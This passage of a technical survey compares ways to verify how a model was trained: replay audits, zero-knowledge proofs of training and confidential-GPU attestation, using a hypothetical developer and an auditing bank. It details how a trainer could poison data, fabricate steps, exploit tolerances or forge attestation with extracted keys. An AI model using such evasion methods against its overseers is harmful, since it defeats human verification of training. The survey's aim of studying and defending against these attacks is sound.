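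Su and colleagues estimated how much computation and storage OVIG would need for a million-step run that trained 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. With a five-member committee, 2,000-step intervals and 5% of the intervals audited, OVIG would add 14.3% to the computation. With one-step intervals, the total would be more than 16 times that of unverified training, mainly because the committee would have to load and authenticate so many checkpoints. The longer intervals would also reduce storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Training all 4 billion weights would require about 160 times as much storage, plus space for the state that most common optimizers keep.

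An audit of 5% of the intervals means 25 out of 500, so the committee has only a 5% chance of finding a single false one. The deposit is supposed to make cheating unprofitable despite these odds. The amount L that a caught provider loses must satisfy

L > (S + (1 − p)V) / (p − η) − R

where S is what the provider saves by cheating, V is any other benefit it gets from success, p is the chance of detection, η is the chance that the committee rejects honest work, and R is the payment for the job. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 would be enough for their example. But suppose a backdoor is worth $1 million to the provider. With p at 5% and η at 0.5%, the formula gives a deposit of about $21 million. OVIG therefore seems better suited to stopping providers from cutting corners than to stopping sabotage.

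The customer also has to trust most of the committee and let its members see the data. Attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state are outside the system's scope.

### Training Witnesses and replays by the trainer

Liu and Sharma move the replays to the trainer's own machines. A program called the attestor runs alongside the training job. At every step, the attestor records a digest of the batch and short summaries of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. It signs each entry with a new key and links it to the previous entry. After each step, a random draw determines whether the attestor replays it, with a probability of about 1%. The verifier needs only to check the resulting certificate, which takes far less computation than training.

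Each step must start from the weights the previous step produced, so a trainer can't insert an undeclared update between two recorded steps. If the trainer adds undeclared data inside a step, replaying that step should give a different result. In tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

The certificate also contains digests of short runs of tokens, so a verifier can check whether an exact passage was in the training data. The system also measures the size of the training program, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it.

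Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These are the best results so far for language models of that size, but they come from short measurements on small clusters, not from a complete pretraining run.

The same sampling limits apply. A single false step has at most a 1% chance of being replayed, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only after about 300 false steps. Each replay compares the complete optimizer state but, for the weights, only a summary and one weight chosen at random. An attacker might therefore look for changes that leave the summary the same. Liu and Sharma tried this on a 100-million-parameter model, and the summary still exposed every attempt they report. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results, because an attacker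 who found such a change might alter only a tiny share of the weights, and the randomly chosen weight would probably not be one of them.

The biggest weakness is the attestor, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, though they call the protection of the Python parts "best-effort". The assumption is hard to accept for a high-stakes audit, because a determined developer could spend months taking the program apart. Their formal proof instead assumes a cryptographic method of showing that the attestor ran correctly, but the speeds they report are for the disguised program. Running the attestor in a TEE might be a practical compromise.

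The verifier issues a single-use number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so that a trainer can't keep restarting until the checks miss every false step. For large jobs, the verifier would need a way to tell deliberate restarts from ordinary crashes.

### SciCheck's reference run

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who check each other's models. One scientist experiments freely, then publishes a complete plan for one training run before starting it. A second scientist trains a reference model under the same plan and compares gradient statistics from both runs. The second scientist also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

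The tests used three small image and physics models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. SciCheck rejected every run in which the attacker had flipped the signs of gradients or poisoned the training labels. It was less reliable when the attacker skipped part of the training and filled the gap with copied statistics. When 10% of the run was fabricated, SciCheck accepted 31% to 47% of runs, compared with about 35% predicted by the sampling formula. It accepted 2% to 4% of runs when 30% was fabricated, and none when 50% was.

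The gradient statistics barely helped detect fabricated runs, because the attacker had copied them from genuine training. Across all the attacks, the replays alone did as well as the full system or slightly better. They took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, while the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, mostly because of the reference run. That run is still useful for setting the tolerance, but a few short segments might be enough to calibrate it.

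A loose tolerance caused at least one failure, in which the verifier selected a segment where the attacker had skipped the last 15 of 50 steps, and the segment still passed. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the verifier follows the rules, and they haven't yet built the public ledger that would hold the commitments. Larch's model is at least 16,000 times larger than any they tested.

### Costs and trust compared

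| Method | Who reruns how much | What the trainer stores | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier replays the largest movements in each epoch | Regular checkpoints, batch lists, data digests and settings | That forging costs at least as much as training, which later work disproved |
| Memorization test | The verifier measures losses on a sample, without training | Checkpoints, the data and its order | That the trainer added no undeclared data |
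| Dispute protocols | A challenger repeats the whole run, and a referee repeats one step or operation | Checkpoints and digests, plus a rounding log in one version | That at least one party is honest and that honest runs match bit for bit |
| OVIG | Each committee member replays a chosen share, such as 5% | The trained weights and any optimizer state at the end of each interval | Most of the committee, the tolerance, and a deposit large enough to deter cheating |
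| Training Witnesses | The trainer's machines replay about 1% of steps | A signed certificate, which can go straight to the verifier | That the trainer can't alter or imitate the attestor |
| SciCheck | The verifying scientist trains a reference model and replays ten segments | One epoch of checkpoints at a time, plus the selected segments | That the verifying scientist is honest and the trainer can't predict the checks |

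## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Most replay methods require Larch to show some of its training data to an outsider, and checking only a few segments will probably miss a single false step. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems because it is a cryptographic proof that covers every step and reveals none of the data. The trainer, called the prover, generates the proof, and the bank can check it in seconds or less, but generating it takes far more computation than the training itself.

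### The claim and its three guarantees

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a proof that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing else about either. Larch would publish three commitments: D to its data, W₀ to the starting weights and W to the final weights. It would also publish the training algorithm A, including the optimizer and learning rate. If Com is the commitment function, the claim is that there exist data d, randomness r and weights w₀ and w such that

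Com(d) = D, Com(w₀) = W₀, Com(w) = W and w = A(w₀, d, r)

The randomness r includes the batch order. Larch should have to fix r in advance, because it could otherwise choose r to hide changes.

Proving only that matching data exists is slightly too weak, because infinitely many possible files match a short digest. Practical systems therefore prove that Larch knows such data.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, list the three properties that such a proof needs:

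- Completeness: if Larch trained the model as claimed, its proof passes.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, Larch has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.
- Zero knowledge: the bank learns only that the claim is true. Formally, someone who has never seen the data could generate a fake transcript that looks just like a real one, so the real one can't contain anything useful about the data.

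Allen and colleagues warn that blockchain developers often use "zero-knowledge" for any short proof, even one that hides nothing. Before Larch publishes a proof about confidential conversations, it should check that the proof hides their contents.

### How the bank can check without recomputing

Suppose Larch claims that multiplying the matrices X and Y gives Z, and each has 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing Z takes about 69 billion multiplications. A proof avoids this by turning each matrix into a polynomial that passes through all its entries. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If even one entry of Z is wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so a check at one random point (u, v) will expose the error:

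Z(u, v) = Σₖ X(u, k) Y(k, v)

The sumcheck protocol lets the bank check the sum without adding up its 4,096 terms. The prover writes k as 12 binary digits and sends a short polynomial for one digit in each of 12 rounds. The bank then replaces that digit with a random number. At the end, the bank needs only one value of X and one of Y, which the prover supplies with evidence that they match its commitments. Liao and colleagues work with about 2²⁵⁴ possible values for each number, so a wrong product would pass the sumcheck less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

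The basic protocol reveals a few values of the polynomials, so a zero-knowledge version sends commitments to them instead. Larch can replace the bank's random numbers with hashes of everything it has already committed to. It can then produce the proof without the bank and publish it for anyone to check.

### One training step as a proof

A proof of one gradient step has four parts:

1. **Integers.** Larch converts every number to a whole number. With 14 binary digits after the point, 0.031 becomes 508 and 0.5 becomes 8,192. Their product is 4,161,536, which Larch divides by 2¹⁴ to get 254, or 0.0155. It also has to prove that it rounded the division correctly.
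2. **Forward pass.** The sumcheck protocol covers the matrix products. For other functions, such as the exponentials in attention, a public table lists the allowed inputs with their approximate outputs, and Larch proves that every pair it used is in the table.
3. **Backward pass.** Larch proves the gradient calculation in the same way, working from the last layer to the first, with extra tables for derivatives.
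4. **Update.** Larch proves that it subtracted the gradient times the learning rate from the old weights, and commits to the new ones. Optimizers such as AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients, so the proof has to cover those too.

The table check also depends on a random number. Let sᵢ be the pairs Larch used, each combined into one number, tⱼ the table's entries, and mⱼ the number of times Larch used entry j. For a random β,

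Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

If any pair isn't in the table, the two sides differ for almost every β. Liao and colleagues use tables of 65,536 entries, which are too small for the exponentials, so they split each input into five parts and multiply the results.

Whole-number sums don't depend on the order of addition, which removes the rounding problem that makes replays hard. But the proof then covers a run in whole-number arithmetic. If Larch trained its released model in ordinary floating point, the weights wouldn't match W. Larch would have to repeat the run in whole-number arithmetic and release those weights instead.

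Larch could prove each step separately, but 100,000 proofs would be a burden to store and check. In Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, each proof covers both the current step and the validity of the previous proof, so the last proof covers the whole run and is no bigger than the first. Proving time still grows with every step. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) reports this growth for folding, a related method that merges the claims about successive steps into one, though it tested inference rather than training. With a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, folding took 59 seconds for 64 steps and about 210 seconds for 256. The folded proof was 1.4 kilobytes and took 7.9 milliseconds to verify.

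### Why training costs more to prove than inference

Zero-knowledge proofs were once impractical even for inference. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), an older general-purpose scheme would take more than a decade to generate a proof for VGG16, an image classifier, while a system designed for such networks was 18,000 times more efficient.

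Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and an optimizer update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) found that committing to a model's weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one A100 GPU. For inference, the developer does this once and reuses the commitment, but full training changes every weight at every step, so these commitments alone would take 17 to 19 minutes per step for an 8-billion-parameter model.

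### Kaizen and the distance to large runs

The first practical proofs of training, published in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen extended them to VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on a batch of 16 images takes 15 minutes, 24 times faster than with generic recursive proofs. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, no matter how long the training run is.

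At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A GPU could probably do one of these training steps in a few milliseconds, so proving takes roughly 100,000 times as long as training. Larch's 8-billion-parameter model is 800 times larger than VGG-11, so its proof would take about 2,300 years if proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. This estimate doesn't account for the much larger batches that language models use. Larch could shorten the wait by having many machines prove different steps at once after the run, but the total computation would stay the same.

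Other systems for small networks are faster. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves layers and steps in parallel. It reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64, though *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for a network of that size. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) takes 70.1 seconds to prove each step for a recurrent network with 12 million parameters, so 100,000 steps would take 81 days. Its proof is only 165 kilobytes.

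*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that the final weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data, without proving the individual training steps. This method suits models with a single best solution, such as regularized logistic regression, but a language model has many different sets of weights that fit its data about equally well.

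### Proofs for language models

The largest models in this research have 13 billion parameters, and the systems reach that size by proving much less than a full training run. Liao and colleagues freeze the base model and train LoRA adapters on only one of the weight matrices in each layer. Proving a training step with a batch of one example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for the largest. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the slowest rate, 10,000 examples would take about 93 days on one GPU. The system doesn't combine the proofs of successive steps, so the bank would also have to check each one, which takes up to 3.7 seconds.

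Liao and colleagues' gradient formula also seems to contain a mistake. Each layer of the model adds its input to its output, but the formula leaves out the gradient that flows through this addition. If their code follows the formula, it proves a different calculation from standard LoRA training. Soundness doesn't protect the bank from this error, because it guarantees only that Larch followed the encoded algorithm. Someone still has to check that the encoding matches the algorithm Larch declared.

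*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* makes the most ambitious claims. Its system, VFT, also trains only adapters, but supports AdamW and combines all the steps into one proof. The paper reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, a final proof of about 4 megabytes, verification in under 200 milliseconds, and a 2% to 3% increase in perplexity. It concludes that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The paper names neither the base model nor its size, and it gives no proof library or address for the code, so nobody can repeat the measurements. Its numbers also conflict. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the paper reports passes of 10,000 steps. Its limits on each type of data add up to 15,600 examples per pass, which is enough for only 244 steps. The reported speed is also hard to believe, because VFT would have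 to prove a batch of 64 long sequences several times faster than Liao and colleagues prove a single example.

VFT also accepts updated values that are within a tolerance for approximation errors, and an attacker could exploit this tolerance, as with replays. According to the paper, VFT enforces the tolerance at every step, but this doesn't prevent changes that stay within it.

Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves a finished model's loss on test text, not how the model was trained, because Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical. The developer commits to a checkpoint, an auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the loss without revealing the weights. Since the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. This could help the bank verify an evaluation result, but it doesn't verify the training data.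 The reported times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, not measurements of a complete proof.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 130 milliseconds for the run |
| SUMMER | Full training | 12 million | 70 seconds per step | 20 milliseconds for the run |
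| zkLoRA | Adapter training | 13 billion | Up to 249 seconds per one-example step, plus commitments | Up to 3.7 seconds per step |
| VFT | Adapter training | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step, unconfirmed | Under 200 milliseconds for the run |
| zkLLMPoT | One forward pass | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus commitments | Under half a second |

### Proofs and signed statements together

If Larch could afford a full proof, the bank would no longer have to trust Larch's or the cloud platform's account of the computation. The 50,000 conversations that Larch's script downloaded would make the proof fail, because the declared data alone wouldn't produce the same weights.

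But the proof doesn't show where the committed data came from. If Larch labelled a scraped book as licensed, or an attacker poisoned the conversations before Larch committed to them, the proof would still pass. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity, which means that an output really came from a certain program and input, from data integrity, which means that the input really came from a certain source. Even data integrity doesn't guarantee accuracy, because software can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report is correct.

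| Question | Signed provenance statement | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| Did this data produce these weights? | Yes, if the platform is honest | Yes, if the cryptography and the encoding are right |
| Could undeclared data have affected the weights? | Yes, unless the platform blocks it | Only through the starting weights or the choice of randomness |
| Where did the data come from? | Whatever the signer knows | Not covered |
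| Who ran the job, when and where? | Covered | Not covered |

Larch can combine the two by attaching the proof as evidence for one field of the statement. In-toto's format allows annotations on each dependency, so the entry for the data manifest could point to a proof that Larch lists among the byproducts:

```
"resolvedDependencies": [
  { "name": "data manifest root",
    "digest": { "sha256": "e3026b..." },
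    "annotations": {
      "proofCommitment": "71c4d8...",
      "evidence": "training proof"
    } }
],
"byproducts": [
  { "name": "training proof",
    "digest": { "sha256": "0d95e2..." } }
]
```

The bank would verify the statement's signature as before, then run the proof verifier with the commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights. This follows SLSA's advice on added fields, because a consumer whose software ignores the annotation relies on trusting the platform instead. Someone who stole the platform's signing key could sign a false statement about the data but couldn't produce a proof to match it.

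Computing SHA-256 inside a proof takes a lot of computation, so proof systems use other kinds of commitment, and the entry needs both values for the same data. A dishonest trainer could list the SHA-256 digest of a clean dataset next to a commitment to a poisoned one. An auditor with access to the data should therefore compute both values and sign a statement that they correspond to the same data. The bank can check both values for the final weights itself if it has the files and any random values that Larch used in the commitment.

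Larch could start by proving the preference training step in its model's chain of attestations, since that step trains only an adapter. The proof would connect the fine-tuned model to the adapter, and anyone with both files could repeat the merge. The bank would still rely on signed statements for the earlier fine-tuning and, if the base model's developer issued one, for pretraining.

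## Hardware attestation with confidential GPUs

Proving a full training run cryptographically would take Larch many years, so in practice the bank has to trust whoever ran the job. Hardware attestation can reduce how much trust the bank needs. A chip issues a report, signed with a key stored inside it, that identifies the chip and the software loaded on it. If Larch trains inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that issues such reports, the bank no longer has to trust the cloud provider's staff, and the job runs at close to normal speed. But the bank must trust the chip makers and assume that nobody has extracted the keys from the chips.

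### Measured boot and the signed report

Confidential virtual machines (VMs) are the TEEs best suited to training. The processor encrypts the VM's memory, so the host machine's operating system can't read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can join a confidential VM, which extends the protection to the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

Measured boot records which software started in the VM. Each program in the startup sequence hashes the next one before starting it, and the processor combines that digest with the value already in a protected register. If m is the register's value and p is the next program, the new value is

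m′ = H(m ‖ H(p))

Software can add to the register but can't reset it while the machine is running. Each program records the next one's digest before starting it, so an altered program can't erase its own digest. The register's final value is the VM's measurement.

Secure boot is a separate protection that stops a machine from running software that lacks an approved signature. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, NVIDIA's GPUs use it to run only firmware that NVIDIA signed. The bank couldn't determine from secure boot alone which training program ran.

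To get a hardware attestation report and check it, a verifier follows these steps:

1. It sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurement and some settings.
3. The verifier looks for its nonce, which shows that the chip made the report after the request.
4. It follows the certificate chain. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for another key, which signs the next, and the last certificate in the chain covers the chip's own key. The verifier also checks that no certificate has expired and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked one.
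5. It compares the measurement with the value it expects.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists similar checks for a GPU, plus checks that secure boot is on and debugging is off. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses the signing key into each GPU during manufacturing and never exposes it to software.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, while the training program appears only in the CPU's measurement of the VM. The bank therefore needs reports from both chips.

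### Binding a checkpoint to a run

Neither report mentions a model. To connect them to Larch's checkpoint, the training software can create a signing key inside the VM, as Atlas does, and include its digest in the CPU's report. Suppose an auditor holds the key that decrypts Larch's support conversations. A run could then work like this:

1. The VM starts from a disk image that the auditor has approved. It creates a signing key in its encrypted memory, and the private half never leaves.
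2. The auditor sends a nonce n. The CPU's report has a short field that software in the VM can fill, and the VM puts H(n ‖ k) there, where k is the public key.
3. The driver in the VM opens an encrypted session with each GPU and collects its report. Without this session, the host could pass on genuine reports from GPUs in some other machine.
4. The auditor checks all the reports, then sends the data key in a form that only this VM can decrypt.
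5. The training program decrypts the conversations, checks them against the data manifest and trains the model.
6. The program signs the result with the private key.

The signed result is

S = Sign(d, r, c, b)

where d is the digest of the finished checkpoint, r is the manifest root, c is the digest of the code and settings, and b is the digest of the starting checkpoint. The bank checks this signature with k, finds the digest of k in the CPU's report, and follows the certificate chain to Intel or AMD. The same values fit into the SLSA statement that Larch already issues, with the reports among the byproducts.

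Every part of this procedure prevents a particular kind of cheating or error:

| Missing part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The operator reuses a report from before someone altered the machine |
| Certificate chain | Ordinary software imitates a chip and signs its own report |
| Expected measurement | A genuine chip reports an altered training program, and nobody notices |
| GPU reports | A GPU with debugging switched on reveals data or returns false results |
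| Restricted data key | The operator copies the conversations and trains another model on them elsewhere |
| Digest of k in the report | Larch signs any checkpoint with its own key and attaches the report from an unrelated job |
| Checkpoint digest | Larch presents a different file as the output of the run |
| Manifest root and settings | The bank knows which program ran, but not on what data or with what settings |

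The restricted data key mainly protects the customers whose conversations are in the dataset. It also lets the auditor count runs, because each new VM has to request it.

The bank probably won't see the report until months after the run, so it can't choose the nonce. It could rely on the auditor's records. Alternatively, the auditor could use the latest root digest of a transparency log as the nonce, which would let the bank confirm for itself that the report is no older than that digest.

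Larch's hidden download of 50,000 conversations could still pass all these checks if the approved disk image contained the script that fetched them, so somebody has to read the program behind the measurement. The auditor could approve only images that block every connection except those to the declared data and the job's other machines. This would make the run hermetic, and an engineer or cloud employee couldn't remove the block without changing the measurement. The disk image also needs a reproducible build so that the auditor can calculate the expected measurement from source code.

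### Reports and replacements in a thousand-GPU job

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode. A job that uses several GPUs on one host must assign them all to a single VM. A thousand GPUs in machines of eight therefore need 125 VMs and at least 1,125 reports, one for each GPU and one for each VM. On Hopper machines, attestation also covers the switches that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* counts four switches per machine, which brings the total to 1,625 reports. Larch's fine-tuning run on 16 H100s would need 26 reports.

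One VM can act as a coordinator that checks the other machines and signs the root of a Merkle tree over their attestation reports. The coordinator's own report shows that it ran an approved checking program, so the bank can read that report first and sample the rest instead of reading them all.

Machines will fail during a long run. A replacement should pass the same checks before it receives the data key. Otherwise, an operator could fake a failure to bring in a machine with altered software. If each of the roughly 105 restarts in Meta's two-month run had replaced one eight-GPU machine, the new machines would have added about 945 attestation reports. Rebooting and checking a thousand-GPU cluster at every restart would have added about 118,000.

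Storing that many reports is easy, but waiting for an outside service to check them could be expensive because a thousand GPUs might sit idle. Intel offers a service that checks the TDX report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's returns no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. NVIDIA also provides software for checking reports locally, which reduces this dependence.

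The signing key is in the VM's memory, so it is lost when the VM stops. A job that resumes after a restart needs a new key and a new set of reports, which fits the practice of attesting a run in segments.

### Which links the hardware protects

GPUs constantly exchange gradients during training, and anyone who can alter those messages can alter the weights. The protection depends on the generation of hardware:

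| Link | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted for up to 72 GPUs |
| Beyond the machine or rack | Left to software | Left to software | Left to software |

Each encrypted message between the CPU and GPU has a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also count the messages, so decryption fails if someone resends an old one.

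Published accounts disagree about multi-GPU support. Ansari's April 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats an earlier paper's finding that confidential GPUs can't yet handle multi-GPU jobs. That was already out of date, since Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes eight-GPU modes for both Hopper and Blackwell. Encryption between B200 GPUs took longer to reach users. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user first found that the links between GPUs didn't appear in a confidential VM, and later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's release notes list multi-GPU support for the B200, and a later version adds the B300.

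According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this for a whole rack.

Ansari's conclusion that TEEs can't yet attest a full frontier training run still seems right, because such runs use many racks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) explains one of the obstacles. Large clusters normally let network cards read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPU's memory to reach another machine. The software in the VMs then has to encrypt and authenticate the data. If it doesn't, whoever controls the network can change gradients in transit while all 1,125 reports remain valid.

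A standard called TDISP lets a device such as a GPU join the confidential VM's protected area directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell GPUs that have a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. A network card that also supported TDISP could read GPU memory inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this because the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet available for their test system.

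### Measured overheads for inference and training

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs with and without confidential mode on one machine with eight B200s. NVIDIA published its own inference tests on B300s.

| Job | Reported cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, four B200s | 1.5% lower throughput |
| Inference, same model, eight B200s | About 3% lower throughput |
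| Inference, 397-billion-parameter model, B300s (NVIDIA) | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, one B200, unmodified software | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, eight B200s, 16-bit | 13% more time |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, eight B200s | 11% more time |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, eight B200s, 8-bit | 24% more time |

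NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance in confidential mode, but throughput fell by an average of 3.9% across its 14 tests. Losses were much larger with unmodified software because a copying step that normally overlaps with computation has to wait in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss to under 1% on a single GPU with patched software, though they tested the patches on a different model.

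Training has a higher overhead because the GPUs exchange much more data, and confidential mode encrypts all of it. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the overhead to this encryption. They put the slowdown in the exchanges at about 10%, but the speeds they list (156 gigabytes per second instead of 185 for one common operation) imply about 16%. Even at 16%, encryption could explain the 13% result only if the GPUs spent roughly 70% of each step exchanging data, so something else may also have contributed.

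The 8-bit result may not apply to well-tuned jobs. In this test, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training even without confidential mode, which suggests that the setup didn't suit 8-bit training.

A 13% slowdown would add about eight days to a two-month run. The benchmark doesn't establish the slowdown for a thousand GPUs, because it left out traffic between machines, startup and hardware attestation. The encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while large training clusters commonly give each GPU a network link of about 50 gigabytes per second. A job that exchanges a lot of data between machines could therefore slow down by much more than 13%.

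Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU timing and the counters that engineers use to find slow code, because both could leak data. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps encryption on and restores the counters, but a verifier should reject reports from GPUs in that mode.

### CPU TEEs that check ordinary GPUs

Many GPUs now in use, including the A100, have no confidential mode. Two designs from 2026 leave the training on such GPUs and run only the checking in a CPU TEE, which is much more widely available than a confidential GPU.

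*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which is designed for customers who supply the data and pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks and sends their digests to the customer. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and a TEE on the provider's machine recomputes them and compares the results within a tolerance. Only the outcome leaves the TEE, so the weights stay private.

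Because the blocks are small, the TEE never has to hold the whole model in memory. The small blocks also affect the odds of catching a cheat. Suppose a 32-layer model trains for 3,000 steps, in blocks of four layers and three steps. That makes 8,000 blocks, and a customer who checks 5% of them replays 400. If the provider used lower precision in every layer for three steps, eight blocks would be false, and the customer would have a 34% chance of finding at least one. If the provider instead trained on different text for those three steps, only the first and last of the eight would fail, because the others never use the text directly. That would lower the chance to about 10%, so a customer who worries about data should check the first and last layers more often.

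Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on real TEE hardware with models of several sizes, and reported low overhead for training and modest overhead for checking. The design would help Larch check its cloud provider. It would be less useful to a bank that suspects Larch, because AFTUNE treats the customer who supplies the data as honest.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, check a specific promise about training. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model. The usual training method shortens each example's gradient g to a maximum length C, then adds random noise z to the sum over a batch of B examples:

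g̃ = (Σ g · min(1, C/|g|) + z) / B

The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out while still claiming to protect customers' privacy. In this design, ordinary GPUs compute, clip and sum the gradients. The CPU's TEE adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work. At the end, the TEE links the released model to the run it checked.

This took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary differentially private training on GPUs. Doing everything inside the CPU's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long for language models. The time saved depends on leaving most steps unchecked. Ge and colleagues found that a trainer who cheated on fewer than 50 steps gained little or no quality and leaked no measurable extra private information, so they designed the checks to catch more frequent cheating. By the sampling formula for replays, a TEE would need to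 check about 5.8% of the steps to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 false ones.

The 50-step threshold comes from attacks that tried to improve the model's quality. In the language-model tests, it was between 0.33% and 0.89% of all steps. A trainer who wanted to plant a backdoor might need fewer steps, so the result doesn't carry over to sabotage.

Ge and colleagues address a weakness of ordinary replays, where small deviations can each stay within the tolerance but still add up. Their TEE keeps a running total of the differences it finds in the steps it checks, and that total has a fixed limit. This lets them bound how far a cheating GPU can push the model without failing the checks.

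### After the machine has started

NVIDIA describes hardware attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. If an attacker exploits a bug in the training software an hour later, the measurement stays the same, and the compromised program can still get anything signed with the signing key. The same applies if the program downloads new code and runs it without recording a digest.

A new attestation report at every checkpoint would show that the VM's recorded software hasn't changed, but it wouldn't reveal altered memory. Limiting what can change is more useful. The VM can have a read-only disk image and no way to log in, and a small program can hold the signing key, separate from the large libraries that training needs. Engineers can still change settings through signed requests, as on an isolated build platform.

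### Trust in the chip makers

The certificate chain ends with the manufacturer, so if the manufacturer lost control of its root key or gave in to government pressure, someone could certify a chip that doesn't exist or sign firmware with a hidden flaw. Using both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services doesn't provide an independent check on the GPUs, because Intel relies on NVIDIA's result.

Even honest manufacturers can make hardware with security flaws. Ansari lists several published attacks on SGX, an older Intel TEE, and warns that hardware is hard to repair if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into it. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but verifiers must then reject reports from machines running the old version and may need to reconsider models trained before the fix.

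### Physical attacks by the machine's owner

In 2025, several academic teams published attacks that require physical access to a server. Researchers used inexpensive equipment to intercept traffic between the processor and its memory, and recovered keys that sign hardware attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a convincing report for a VM that has no protection. This defeats the whole procedure even if the GPUs' keys are safe, because the unprotected VM can present genuine reports from real GPUs.

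Intel and AMD replied that these features are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's white paper also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but one of its listed goals is protection against devices that tap the connections to memory, which are similar to what the researchers used.

The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers, who rent machines in a guarded data centre and worry mostly about malicious software. With provenance, the adversary can be the hardware's owner. If Larch owns its cluster, the party that the bank wants to check has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the machines. If Larch extracted one key, it could sign reports for any number of machines that don't exist until the manufacturer revoked that key.

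Renting from an independent cloud provider reduces this risk, since Larch would need the provider's help to extract a key. If Larch owns the cluster, the auditor could register every processor before the run, seal the machines and inspect them afterwards. Ansari argues that hardware used for oversight should be designed to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. The auditor could also replay a few random segments on other machines, since false checkpoints signed with a stolen key wouldn't match the replay.

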